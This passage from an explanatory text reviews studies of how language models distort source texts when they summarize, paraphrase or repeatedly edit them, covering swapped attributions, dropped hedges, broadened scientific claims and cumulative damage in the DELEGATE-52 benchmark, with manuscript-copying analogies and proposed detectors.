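A model can give a wrong answer without having lost the binding. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight pairs of a noun and an action, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the model's internal numbers.

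The researchers could test the probe on the wrong answers of 14 models. On average, it found the right action in about 32 percent of these cases, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer tended to change too, so the probe wasn't just reading the most recent action. So in some failures the model still had the right pair but didn't use it, though in most the probe's answer was wrong too.

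The probe did little better than chance when a later instruction replaced an earlier pair. This resembles a document in which a person changes jobs or a committee reverses a decision, and errors involving such updates may be especially hard to repair.

None of these experiments tested summarization, so the evidence that compression causes wrong connections is weak. A researcher could test this with two versions of the parish paragraph, one in which Tom tests the water and one in which he repairs the roof. A model would be asked to copy each version word for word and to summarize it in one sentence. If the proposed cause is right, details should move between Ida and Tom mainly in summaries of the version in which Tom tests the water. Compression is not the cause if details move just as often when the model copies the text.

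### Why word overlap misses a swap

Suppose two summaries of the parish paragraph read:

> Ida found lead after the flood and Tom found none after the drought.

> Tom found lead after the flood and Ida found none after the drought.

Both sentences have the same 13 words, all of which occur in the source, so a measure that counts shared words gives them identical scores. Comparing sets of names and numbers fails for the same reason. Counting pairs of neighbouring words hardly helps, because 11 of the 12 pairs are the same and the only difference is "and Tom" in one sentence and "and Ida" in the other.

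### Comparing records of who did what

A better check extracts a record of each event from both texts, with separate fields for who did what, to whom or what, when, and with what result or amount. The second summary above gives these records:

| Text | Who | Action | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ida | tested the water | after the flood | lead in two of nine samples |
| Source | Tom | tested the water | after the drought | no lead |
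| Summary | Tom | tested the water | after the flood | lead |
| Summary | Ida | tested the water | after the drought | no lead |

A program pairs each summary record with the source record that shares the most fields. Missing detail, such as the number of samples, doesn't count as a disagreement. The summary's record for Tom matches Ida's source record in three fields and Tom's own in two, so the program pairs it with Ida's and reports that the summary names the wrong person. A model judge can also catch such errors. Khairy and colleagues' judge caught nearly all the speaker swaps they planted. But comparing the records shows which field to correct.

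Checking whether a wrong detail appears elsewhere in the source helps to classify the error. In "The sexton limewashed the conduit in 1911", the wrong date comes from another source record, which indicates a wrong connection. If the date were 1923, a year that appears nowhere in the source, the error would be an addition or a replacement.

Subbiah and colleagues define their error labels by similar questions, such as what a character did, why something happened, and where or when it happened. Three researchers who sorted 60 errors with these labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51), which suggests that even people can find it difficult to decide which field is wrong.

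Records of rankings and reversals need extra fields. The record for GPT's inverted finding has to include the measure (gap to human summaries), the test (human evaluation) and the place in the ranking (smallest). The record for the taps needs both the general rule and the exception. Extraction can also go wrong, because a model has to work out that "her brother" means Ida's brother before it can fill in Tom's record. A person can check each record quickly if its source sentence is attached.

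### Tables and restated facts

The same records could prevent errors if the model fills them in as a table before it writes the summary. Each row would keep a person's date and result together, and the model may find the right row more easily because the table is close to the summary. This is plausible, but no study seems to have measured its effect on summaries.

The nearest measurement comes from Ravulapalli and colleagues, who took the pair that the probe had read from the model's internal numbers and inserted it just before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models, with the largest gain in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from 28 to 69 percent. Inserting a wrong pair in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, so a mistake in a table would probably spread to the summary.

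The reminder also lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the model that needed it least, from 94 to 89 percent. Current leading models might gain little on short lists. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A table written by the model does not, but it contains only what the model extracted from the source, so the source should stay in the context window alongside the table.

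Meeting summaries can use a simpler arrangement, with one sentence per speaker. One prompt in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* requires this format, with each speaker's label exactly as it appears in the transcript and each sentence based only on that speaker's own words. This separates the speakers but loses the order of the discussion unless the model also records who replied to whom.

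When two people or documents have similar names, the model should include a distinguishing detail every time it mentions one. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks with software. The models always chose the right tool but sometimes emailed the wrong Alex or rescheduled the wrong launch meeting. Rules that accounted for the identity of the person or item before an action prevented these errors in the test. A summarizer could write "Alex Reed from accounts" throughout, and leave the name ambiguous where the source doesn't show which Alex it means.

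## Making claims stronger or smoother than the source

A summary can connect all the facts correctly but still state them more confidently or broadly than the source does. For example, the source says the lead "may have come" from the conduit, but the summary says it did.

### Copyists who improved the text

Some copyists changed a text to polish its style, remove a difficulty or bring it into line with doctrine. In Mark 15:34, Jesus cries from the cross "why have you forsaken me", but one branch of the manuscript tradition has "why have you mocked me". The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman reviews three explanations in *How Can We Possibly Know a Scribe's Intentions?* Someone may have confused two similar Semitic verbs. The scene, in which almost everyone mocks Jesus, may have suggested the change. Or a scribe may have wanted to take a favourite verse away from the Gnostics, some of whom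 read "forsaken" as proof that the divine Christ left Jesus before he died.

Ehrman thinks nobody can know what a scribe intended, so he classifies such changes by their effect. The reading "mocked" made the verse useless to the Gnostics, whether or not the scribe meant it to. Mugridge doubts that deliberate change was common and attributes most variants to carelessness or simple piety.

Copyists rarely seem to have improved the sense of a text. Wilson classified 2,279 readings that each occur in only one Greek manuscript of the New Testament, and are therefore probably copyists' changes. Only 8 made the sense easier, while 244 made it harder without turning it into nonsense. 188 made the style easier and 606 made it harder. In two earlier counts that Wilson cites, by Colwell and Royse, fewer than 1 percent of such readings removed a difficulty. But these counts probably miss the most successful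 improvements, because a change that later copyists reproduced no longer occurs in only one manuscript.

Training may lead a model to make the kinds of changes that scribes made on purpose. Raters may prefer prose that is clear, confident, agreeable or short, and a model trained on their preferences might then give other people's sentences the same qualities. If this is the cause, a model should strengthen claims more often after this training than before it.

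### Removing one qualifier at a time

Suppose a researcher writes this invented finding:

> Among 60 night nurses at one hospital, short naps may have reduced charting errors.

The table removes one restriction at a time and then turns the result into advice.

| Version | What the author is now committed to |
|---|---|
| Among 60 night nurses at one hospital, short naps reduced charting errors. | The naps caused the drop, and not, for example, a run of quiet shifts. |
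| Among night nurses, short naps reduced charting errors. | These 60 nurses are typical of night nurses elsewhere. |
| Among night nurses, short naps reduce charting errors. | The effect will continue and will happen again. |
| Short naps reduce charting errors. | It also holds for doctors and for day staff. |
| Short naps reduce errors. | It also holds for other mistakes, such as giving the wrong drug. |
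| Hospitals should let staff nap. | The benefit is worth the cost of covering for sleeping staff. |

None of the versions contradicts the source, and each differs only slightly from the one before. But if a study of doctors on day shifts found that naps make no difference, it would cast doubt on "Short naps reduce charting errors" without affecting the original finding.

How doubtful the claim is depends on how the reader interprets it, because it doesn't say how many people it covers. Linguists call such a statement a generic. "Children like sweets", for instance, could refer to some, most or all children. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics differently.

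### 4,900 summaries of scientific texts

The largest study of broadened claims is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles. Two people coded a text as "generalized" if its conclusions included at least one of three things:

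- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", where a narrower claim would name the participants or give a number
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients"

A third person, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed well with the first two coders (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

The main results for recent models come from 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalized. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries were generalized under three requests. One asked only for a summary, one also told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

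| Model | Simple | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
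| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, so the number of generalized abstracts rose by 45 from the original 20.

When Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times as likely as the abstracts to generalize, they are comparing odds, not counts. In the table, the odds are 20 to 80 for the abstracts and 89 to 11 for LLaMA 3.3. The ratio of these odds is about 32, while the ratio of the counts, 89 to 20, is about 4.5. The published figure is also adjusted for other factors, such as the wording of the request. For all models together, the odds of generalizing were twice those of the abstracts. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

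One of the broadened abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. At two specified weekly doses, the drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 described it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. This description omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and included a claim of safety that was not in the trial's quoted conclusion.

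The request to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. They also didn't specify which inaccuracies to avoid, so a model could follow the request by getting every number right and still write in the present tense.

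Experts had also summarized the same 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized summary were nearly five times as high for the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts.

### Whether a broader claim is a fault

The psychologist Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study compares summaries with abstracts, the most cautious part of a scientific paper. Abstracts are deliberately short and defensive, while researchers routinely go further than their data in the discussion section. Readers of a summary also want to know what the results mean. By this argument, the study shows that models make the wording of abstracts less cautious, but not that they exaggerate the evidence.

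He is right that the coding treats very different changes alike. One abstract stated that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers. DeepSeek's summary kept the population but changed the verb to "is associated". The coding counts this as a broadened claim, just as it does the dulaglutide summary, though it would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee themselves accept that generics can be justified and can make science easier to follow.

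The objection is less convincing as a defence of the summaries. Researchers who generalize in a discussion section are making their own claim and can explain it, but a model that generalizes in a summary attributes the broader claim to researchers who may have avoided it for lack of evidence. The experts at *Journal Watch* also wrote useful summaries without broadening much, although, as Grawitch points out, they wrote for doctors rather than the public. A model's view of what a finding means in practice can go in a separate note, like any other addition.

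### Lost hedges in newer models

Grawitch also tried the three requests on the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they did not reliably produce the same generalizations, though he calls this an anecdote. No full replication on newer models seems to exist, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related change, the loss of expressed uncertainty. In one example, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

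Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and also rewrote them as news. They paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and also simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its source, with neither labeled, and rated on a five-point scale which was more certain. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory answers counted as a tie.

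The models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of the scientific sentences they paraphrased and 44 to 75 percent of those they turned into news. For radiology, the range was 13 to 38 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-8B made scientific claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B shifted them in each direction about equally often. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56 percent of its news rewrites, compared with 75 percent for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano.

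The exact percentages are uncertain because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 annotators, agreement was low (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The judge's ratings matched the average opinion better than a typical annotator's, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, but it could still be wrong about many individual sentences. The direction of the change is better evidence than the total, because random errors by the judge would make about as many claims look weakened as strengthened.

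By the same measure, journalists' published versions of these findings differed in certainty in 24 percent of cases. The comparison isn't controlled, since the journalists had other information and aims, but it suggests that news writing doesn't require as much change as the models made.

Cautious wording is the proposed trigger for this class of error, and most of the models strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences. Part of this is unavoidable, because a tentative sentence has more room to become certain. By the same reasoning, models should often weaken sentences that are already certain, but they weakened only 20 to 50 percent of them. Claude Haiku and Gemini strengthened about 20 percent of the sentences that were already confident, so the error can occur without a hedge.

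Changes were less frequent in whole documents but more one-sided. When models summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims and strengthened 3 to 11 times as many as they weakened. Belem and colleagues have not yet checked this version of their method against human judgments.

### What changes when a model polishes an essay

Polishing can also change an author's position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. The study gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

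One student concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready *until* it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit removed "perhaps", reversed the reason and added a condition. The reversed reason does not support the conclusion. Some of the new material may have come from the expert's comments, which the model also had.

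The students' own revisions shifted the embeddings of their text slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions caused larger shifts, all in a similar direction, which in the published examples meant more support for self-driving cars. Some of this shift may reflect style, since embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent.

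The same researchers had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. People who let GPT-4o mini write much of the text produced neutral essays 69 percent more often than people without a model. This is weaker evidence that the model changed their stance, because the researchers randomized only who could use it. Participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

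Other studies found shifts in various directions. When Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments for *CLEAR* (2025), sentiment fell by more than 20 percent in 335 texts and rose by more than 20 percent in 211, and the average moved slightly towards neutral. The rewrites also merged sentences and lost many of the premises. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, most models changed the framing of about 15 percent of the texts they summarized, and Phi-3-mini changed 34.5 percent. The models tended to play down praise in product reviews, which a general preference for agreeable prose would not explain.

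Published writing may already show the loss of hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from machine-learning conferences before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 23 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with models deleting hedges without adding emphasis. But the study didn't compare drafts with edited versions, and the field also changed over those years.

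### Whether preference training is the cause

The best evidence for the proposed cause comes from a study of how models answer questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version trained on example answers used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the version trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty.

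They then looked for the source of the difference. Preference training often uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to score answers. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In its training data, 5.02 percent of rejected answers contained hedges, compared with 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. So raters didn't favour emphasis, but they did mark down doubt, and the easiest way for a model to please them is to delete hedges such as "may".

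Newer reward models are also biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the models tested preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer dropped by an average of 22.6 percent when that answer was hedged.

Preference training may not be the only stage responsible. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured confident errors in successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The rate rose from about 0.3 percent in the base model to 1.2 percent after training on example answers, before any preference data was used. It then rose to 2.8 percent after preference training and 3.8 percent after training on tasks checked by a program rather than by raters.

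Evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning makes a model's style less like human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the base version of LLaMA 3.1 reproduced the variety of human English better than any other model tested. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Average divergence from human style rose in three of the four pairs, by 138 to 1,194 percent, and fell by 14 percent in the other. The study found no statistically significant increase overall, but with so few pairs, only a very consistent effect could have been significant.

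None of these studies had the models rewrite a text, so Belem and colleagues leave the cause open. They tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. Another possibility is that models learn each genre's habits from general text, where claims are bold in science news and cautious in radiology reports. That would explain the lower rates in radiology without any influence from raters.

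A researcher could test this directly by giving each version of Tülu 3 the same hedged sentences to paraphrase, with a few examples to show the base model the task, and counting the lost hedges. If preference training is the cause, the count should rise most at that step, and swapped names or skipped clauses should not rise with it. If the base model already drops as many hedges as the final one, the problem comes from the general text used to train it.

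### Comparing scope, certainty and tense

A general support check can easily pass a slightly widened claim. "Short naps reduce charting errors" doesn't contradict the finding about the nurses and shares most of its words. The finding doesn't imply this claim, but an entailment checker usually gives a score, and any claim that scores above a threshold passes. A checker that first splits the summary into short claims may also drop the qualifiers, so it no longer tests what the summary said.

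A better detector would compare each claim with its source field by field. In the following example from Peters and Chin-Yee, LLaMA 3.3 summarizes a text about two drugs that prevent blood clots after a hip or knee replacement.

| Field | Abstract | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Aspirin "resulted in" more clots than enoxaparin | The study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective | Weaker |
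| Tense | Past | Present | Broader |
| Patients | People having the operation for osteoarthritis | Anyone having the operation | Broader |
| Period | Within 90 days | None given | Broader |

A detector that checked only for lost hedges would rate this summary as more cautious than the abstract. Scope and certainty can change in opposite directions, so the detector has to report them separately.

Word lists are an easy way to fill in some fields, but they miss changes in the verb. Changing "is linked to" to "reduces" turns a correlation into a cause without removing a hedging word such as "may". Trained detectors can also miss these changes. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that compares press releases with abstracts, found that its models failed most often when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a qualified one.

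A detector has to judge the strength of a summary's claims against the source, because normal caution varies by field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences, where a proof needs no hedge. A detector with one fixed standard would flag faithful summaries of mathematics and miss inflated summaries of sociology. Scoring each text separately also misses small differences. Belem and colleagues found that earlier detectors that worked this way gave nearly every text a high score for certainty, so their judge compares the two texts directly.

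### Instructions, restricted edits and temperature

Asking a model to preserve a specific quality, such as certainty, works better than asking it to be accurate. Belem and colleagues successively added instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original level of certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent, and the share of news rewrites fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards stronger claims. For paraphrases, the models then strengthened and weakened claims equally often.

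They suggest generating several versions and keeping one that a checker accepts. If each version independently had a 40 percent chance of being wrong, at least one of three would be right 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). The real gain would be smaller, because a model that drops a hedge once will probably drop it again, and the checker can make mistakes.

The student essays show that telling a model to change as little as possible when editing is not enough. Software that keeps the rest of the text fixed can also require the user to approve any edit to a number, a negation, a tense or a word such as "perhaps". For summaries, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction telling the model to report results in the past tense. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of either safeguard.

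The evidence on temperature is contradictory. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized summary were 76 percent lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. But Belem and colleagues found that choosing the most probable token increased changes in certainty by 9 to 20 percent, mostly towards stronger claims.

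Both results are possible because at temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable wording. Suppose a model gives "reduces" a probability of 0.6 and "may reduce" 0.4. Sampling from these probabilities drops the hedge 60 percent of the time, while temperature 0 always drops it. If the probabilities are reversed, sampling drops the hedge 40 percent of the time and temperature 0 never does. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so users need to try both settings on their own kind of text.

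## How errors build up when a text is rewritten many times

If a summary drops the "may" from a cautious finding, a model that writes a press release from that summary can follow its source accurately and still overstate the finding. A scribe who accurately copied a faulty exemplar passed on its errors in the same way.

### Inherited errors and family trees

Editors use inherited errors to work out how manuscripts are related. Suppose four copies of the parish paragraph survive without the original. Copies A and B have "1917" and "Irma Marsh", while C and D have "1911" and "Ida Marsh". If the editor decides that "1917" and "Irma" are errors, A and B probably descend from a lost copy that already had both, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same two mistakes independently. The correct readings in C and D don't show that they are closely related, because any copy could have inherited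 them from the original. If A has the sentence about the vestry but B lacks it, A can't be a copy of B unless someone restored the sentence from elsewhere.

The family tree affects how the editor counts the evidence. A and B count as one witness for the year 1917, and fifty more copies of A would not add another.

When two copies share a mistake that scribes easily make on their own, the mistake is poor evidence that the copies are related. Two scribes can independently skip the text between the same two words, and the people who transcribed Italian television for Chiari made some identical errors independently. Models may make the same errors even more often, because they learn from similar text. Two summaries that both change "limewashed" to "whitewashed" may be unrelated, but if both mention a chemist called Irma, they probably have a common ancestor, or one derives from the other.

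A later rewrite can also hide an inherited error, as when scribes changed the number to fit Martianus Capella's shortened list.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how such errors accumulate. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 test cases across 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. Each case has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten possible edits.

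The researchers chose edits that a second instruction can undo, so they could check the model's work without a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model splits a non-profit organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If an edit would destroy information, such as the order of the sections, the model has to save that information in a separate file. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits, and each edit starts from the result of the one before.

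For each field, a program scores the final document against the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score and tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a fifth of the words are wrong. The researchers wrote these programs because general similarity scores missed many serious errors.

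The table shows average scores for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can be a poor guide to a long series of edits. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python files almost perfectly, but Python was an exception. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

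A model that ignored every instruction would score 100, so a second model checked 12,409 individual edits to see whether the instructions had been followed. About 94 percent of the edits carried out at least part of the instruction, but about 17 percent were only partial. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

The tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are sixteen months apart, which shows how quickly results can improve. Much stronger models have appeared since, but nobody seems to have published their scores.

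### A few large failures

Most documents stay nearly intact through many round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, even though the averages decline gradually. Drops of at least 10 points account for 81 percent of GPT 5.4's total loss, 86 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 97 percent of the weakest model's.

Gemini had no such drop in 62 percent of its runs. In the other 38 percent, the large drops cost about 50 points per run. Smaller errors cost every model between 3 and 8 points over 20 edits, so nearly all of the difference between strong and weak models comes from large failures. (Weak models also soon had less left to lose.)

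Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content by counting elements such as ledger entries:

coverage = elements in the result / elements in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

alteration = coverage − score

If a model returns 90 entries of a 100-entry ledger and the result scores 0.70, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and alteration for the other 0.20. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for the two weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet.

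The count misses a deletion if the model also invents an entry. When the researchers labelled individual failures, deletions made up 28 percent of Claude 4.6 Opus's failures and 43 percent of GPT 4o's. This difference is in the same direction as the one from the count, but much smaller. By both measures, the best models mostly altered content, which is harder to notice than a shortened document.

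### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

To test the effect of length, GPT 5.4 was given the same documents in six sizes. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. This extra damage accumulated without speeding up, although the paper describes it as a snowballing effect. At a constant 0.7 points per round trip, it would have reached 7 points after ten.

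In the main experiment, the models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of files that were on related topics but irrelevant to the task, such as a reimbursement policy alongside the ledger. Removing these files raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 points after ten. The scores don't show whether material from these files ended up in the documents or whether the longer input made it harder to find the right passages.

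Giving models tools to read and write files and run programs made the results worse, by 3 points for GPT 5.4 and by 6 on average for the four models tested. A program can change one line without regenerating the rest, but the models often used the tools to write out whole files. GPT 4.1 relied on programs alone in 10 percent of its edits, and GPT 5.4 in 45 percent. Reading files and tool results also made the input two to five times as long. The researchers deliberately left out edits that a short program could do alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that restricts a model to small changes.

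### Why the losses do not simply compound

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip. If every round trip preserved the same share of whatever was left, the score after *n* round trips would be

100 × 0.943^*n*

The actual scores were higher.

| Round trips | Constant loss predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 7 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 71.5 |

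The first round trip lowered the score by 5.7 percent, and the tenth lowered what remained by only 0.8 percent. This is partly because some documents are much harder to preserve than others. Suppose half of them always survive intact and the other half keep 88.6 percent of their score in each round trip. The average after one round trip is again 94.3, but after ten it is about 65, because the easy half is still at 100 while the hard half has fallen to 30. Such differences could explain more than half of the gap. Python files and recipes evidently differ in this way. Sentences do too. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone (2025)* found that some degrade quickly in repeated translation, whichever system translates them.

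Repeating the same edits probably explains much of the rest. Many documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its reversal ten times. The score fell from 94.0 to 87.1, whereas a constant rate of loss would have lowered it to 54. With varied edits on the same documents, it fell to 66.9. Once a ledger has lost the details that splitting it by category tends to drop, it can be split the same way again with little further damage. But repetition can't explain everything, because every document had at least five different edits, and GPT 5.4 was already almost 5 points above the prediction after five round trips.

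A damaged document may also be easier to edit. If entries have disappeared, the document is shorter, and some instructions no longer have anything to act on. Scores also rose occasionally, so GPT 5.4's net loss was 28.5 points per run, although its drops added up to 32.7.

None of this means that the damage stops. In runs of 100 edits, GPT 5.4 ended below 60.

### From structured files to prose

The paper attracted a lot of discussion, and in May 2026 Microsoft Research published a response, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long work with little human checking, not a measure of how useful models are. It puts the loss at 19 to 34 percent for strong models and below 1 percent for Python. It also notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools, but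 gives no scores for such a system.

The results don't transfer directly to prose. A program can parse most of the benchmark's documents, and every edit must be exactly reversible. An edit such as "Improve the style" isn't, because many different results would be acceptable. A program also can't easily tell whether a reworded paragraph has lost something.

Rewriting may well damage prose more than structured files. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering documents and 89.9 on everyday ones such as recipes, and it generally did worse on documents that resembled prose.

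In the same analysis, documents with more repeated five-word sequences were damaged slightly less. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which repetition made models lose their place, but repeated sequences averaged only 3 to 7 percent of the text in each group of fields, and the repetitive documents also tended to have the most numbers and structure. Table entries, unlike blocks of *a*s and *b*s, usually have a date or code that distinguishes them. The finding suggests that ordinary amounts of repetition are not a major cause of damage in structured files.

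### Repeated translation and paraphrase

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the final version with the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The table summarizes what happened to one news item that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated into Thai and back.

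| Round | What the English text reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 2 | The slab damaged a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine because a rock fell off it and made cars swerve. |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it and caused an explosion. |
| 100 | A small car gets the compensation instead. |

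The number 50,000 stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, but by the tenth it was attached to the fine instead of the car, a wrong connection. The explosion is an addition. The change from a fine to compensation looks like a repair, since a vehicle hit by a rock is more likely to get compensation than a fine. Each version makes some sense by itself, and a model given only the latest one can't restore the lorry driver.

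Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the claims in each version against the original. When Llama translated news articles through Thai, the share of supported claims fell more than four times as fast as it did through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. When Llama and a weaker model, Mistral 7B, took turns translating through both French and Thai, only about 6 percent of the claims were still supported after ten rounds. That left little for later rounds to corrupt, and after 100 rounds the share was 4 percent.

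Repeated paraphrasing within English also caused a steady loss of facts, with no clear sign of levelling off after 100 rounds. In translation through French, accuracy kept falling at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature close to 0 it fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. More detailed instructions to preserve the meaning also reduced the loss.

*The PIMMUR Principles (2025)* found that instructions had a similar effect when it re-examined an earlier experiment in which 15 model-driven agents passed on a message. The original instructions told the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning changed significantly faster.

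### Whether texts drift or converge

The changes to the lorry story seem random, but repeated paraphrasing can also settle into a pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The results soon alternated between two similar versions. One original sentence was about preventing 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o mini wrote "dominating the minority" in the seventh round, "overpowering the minority" in the eighth and "dominating" again in the ninth.

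The researchers measured this with

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*Tᵢ*, *Tᵢ*₋₂)

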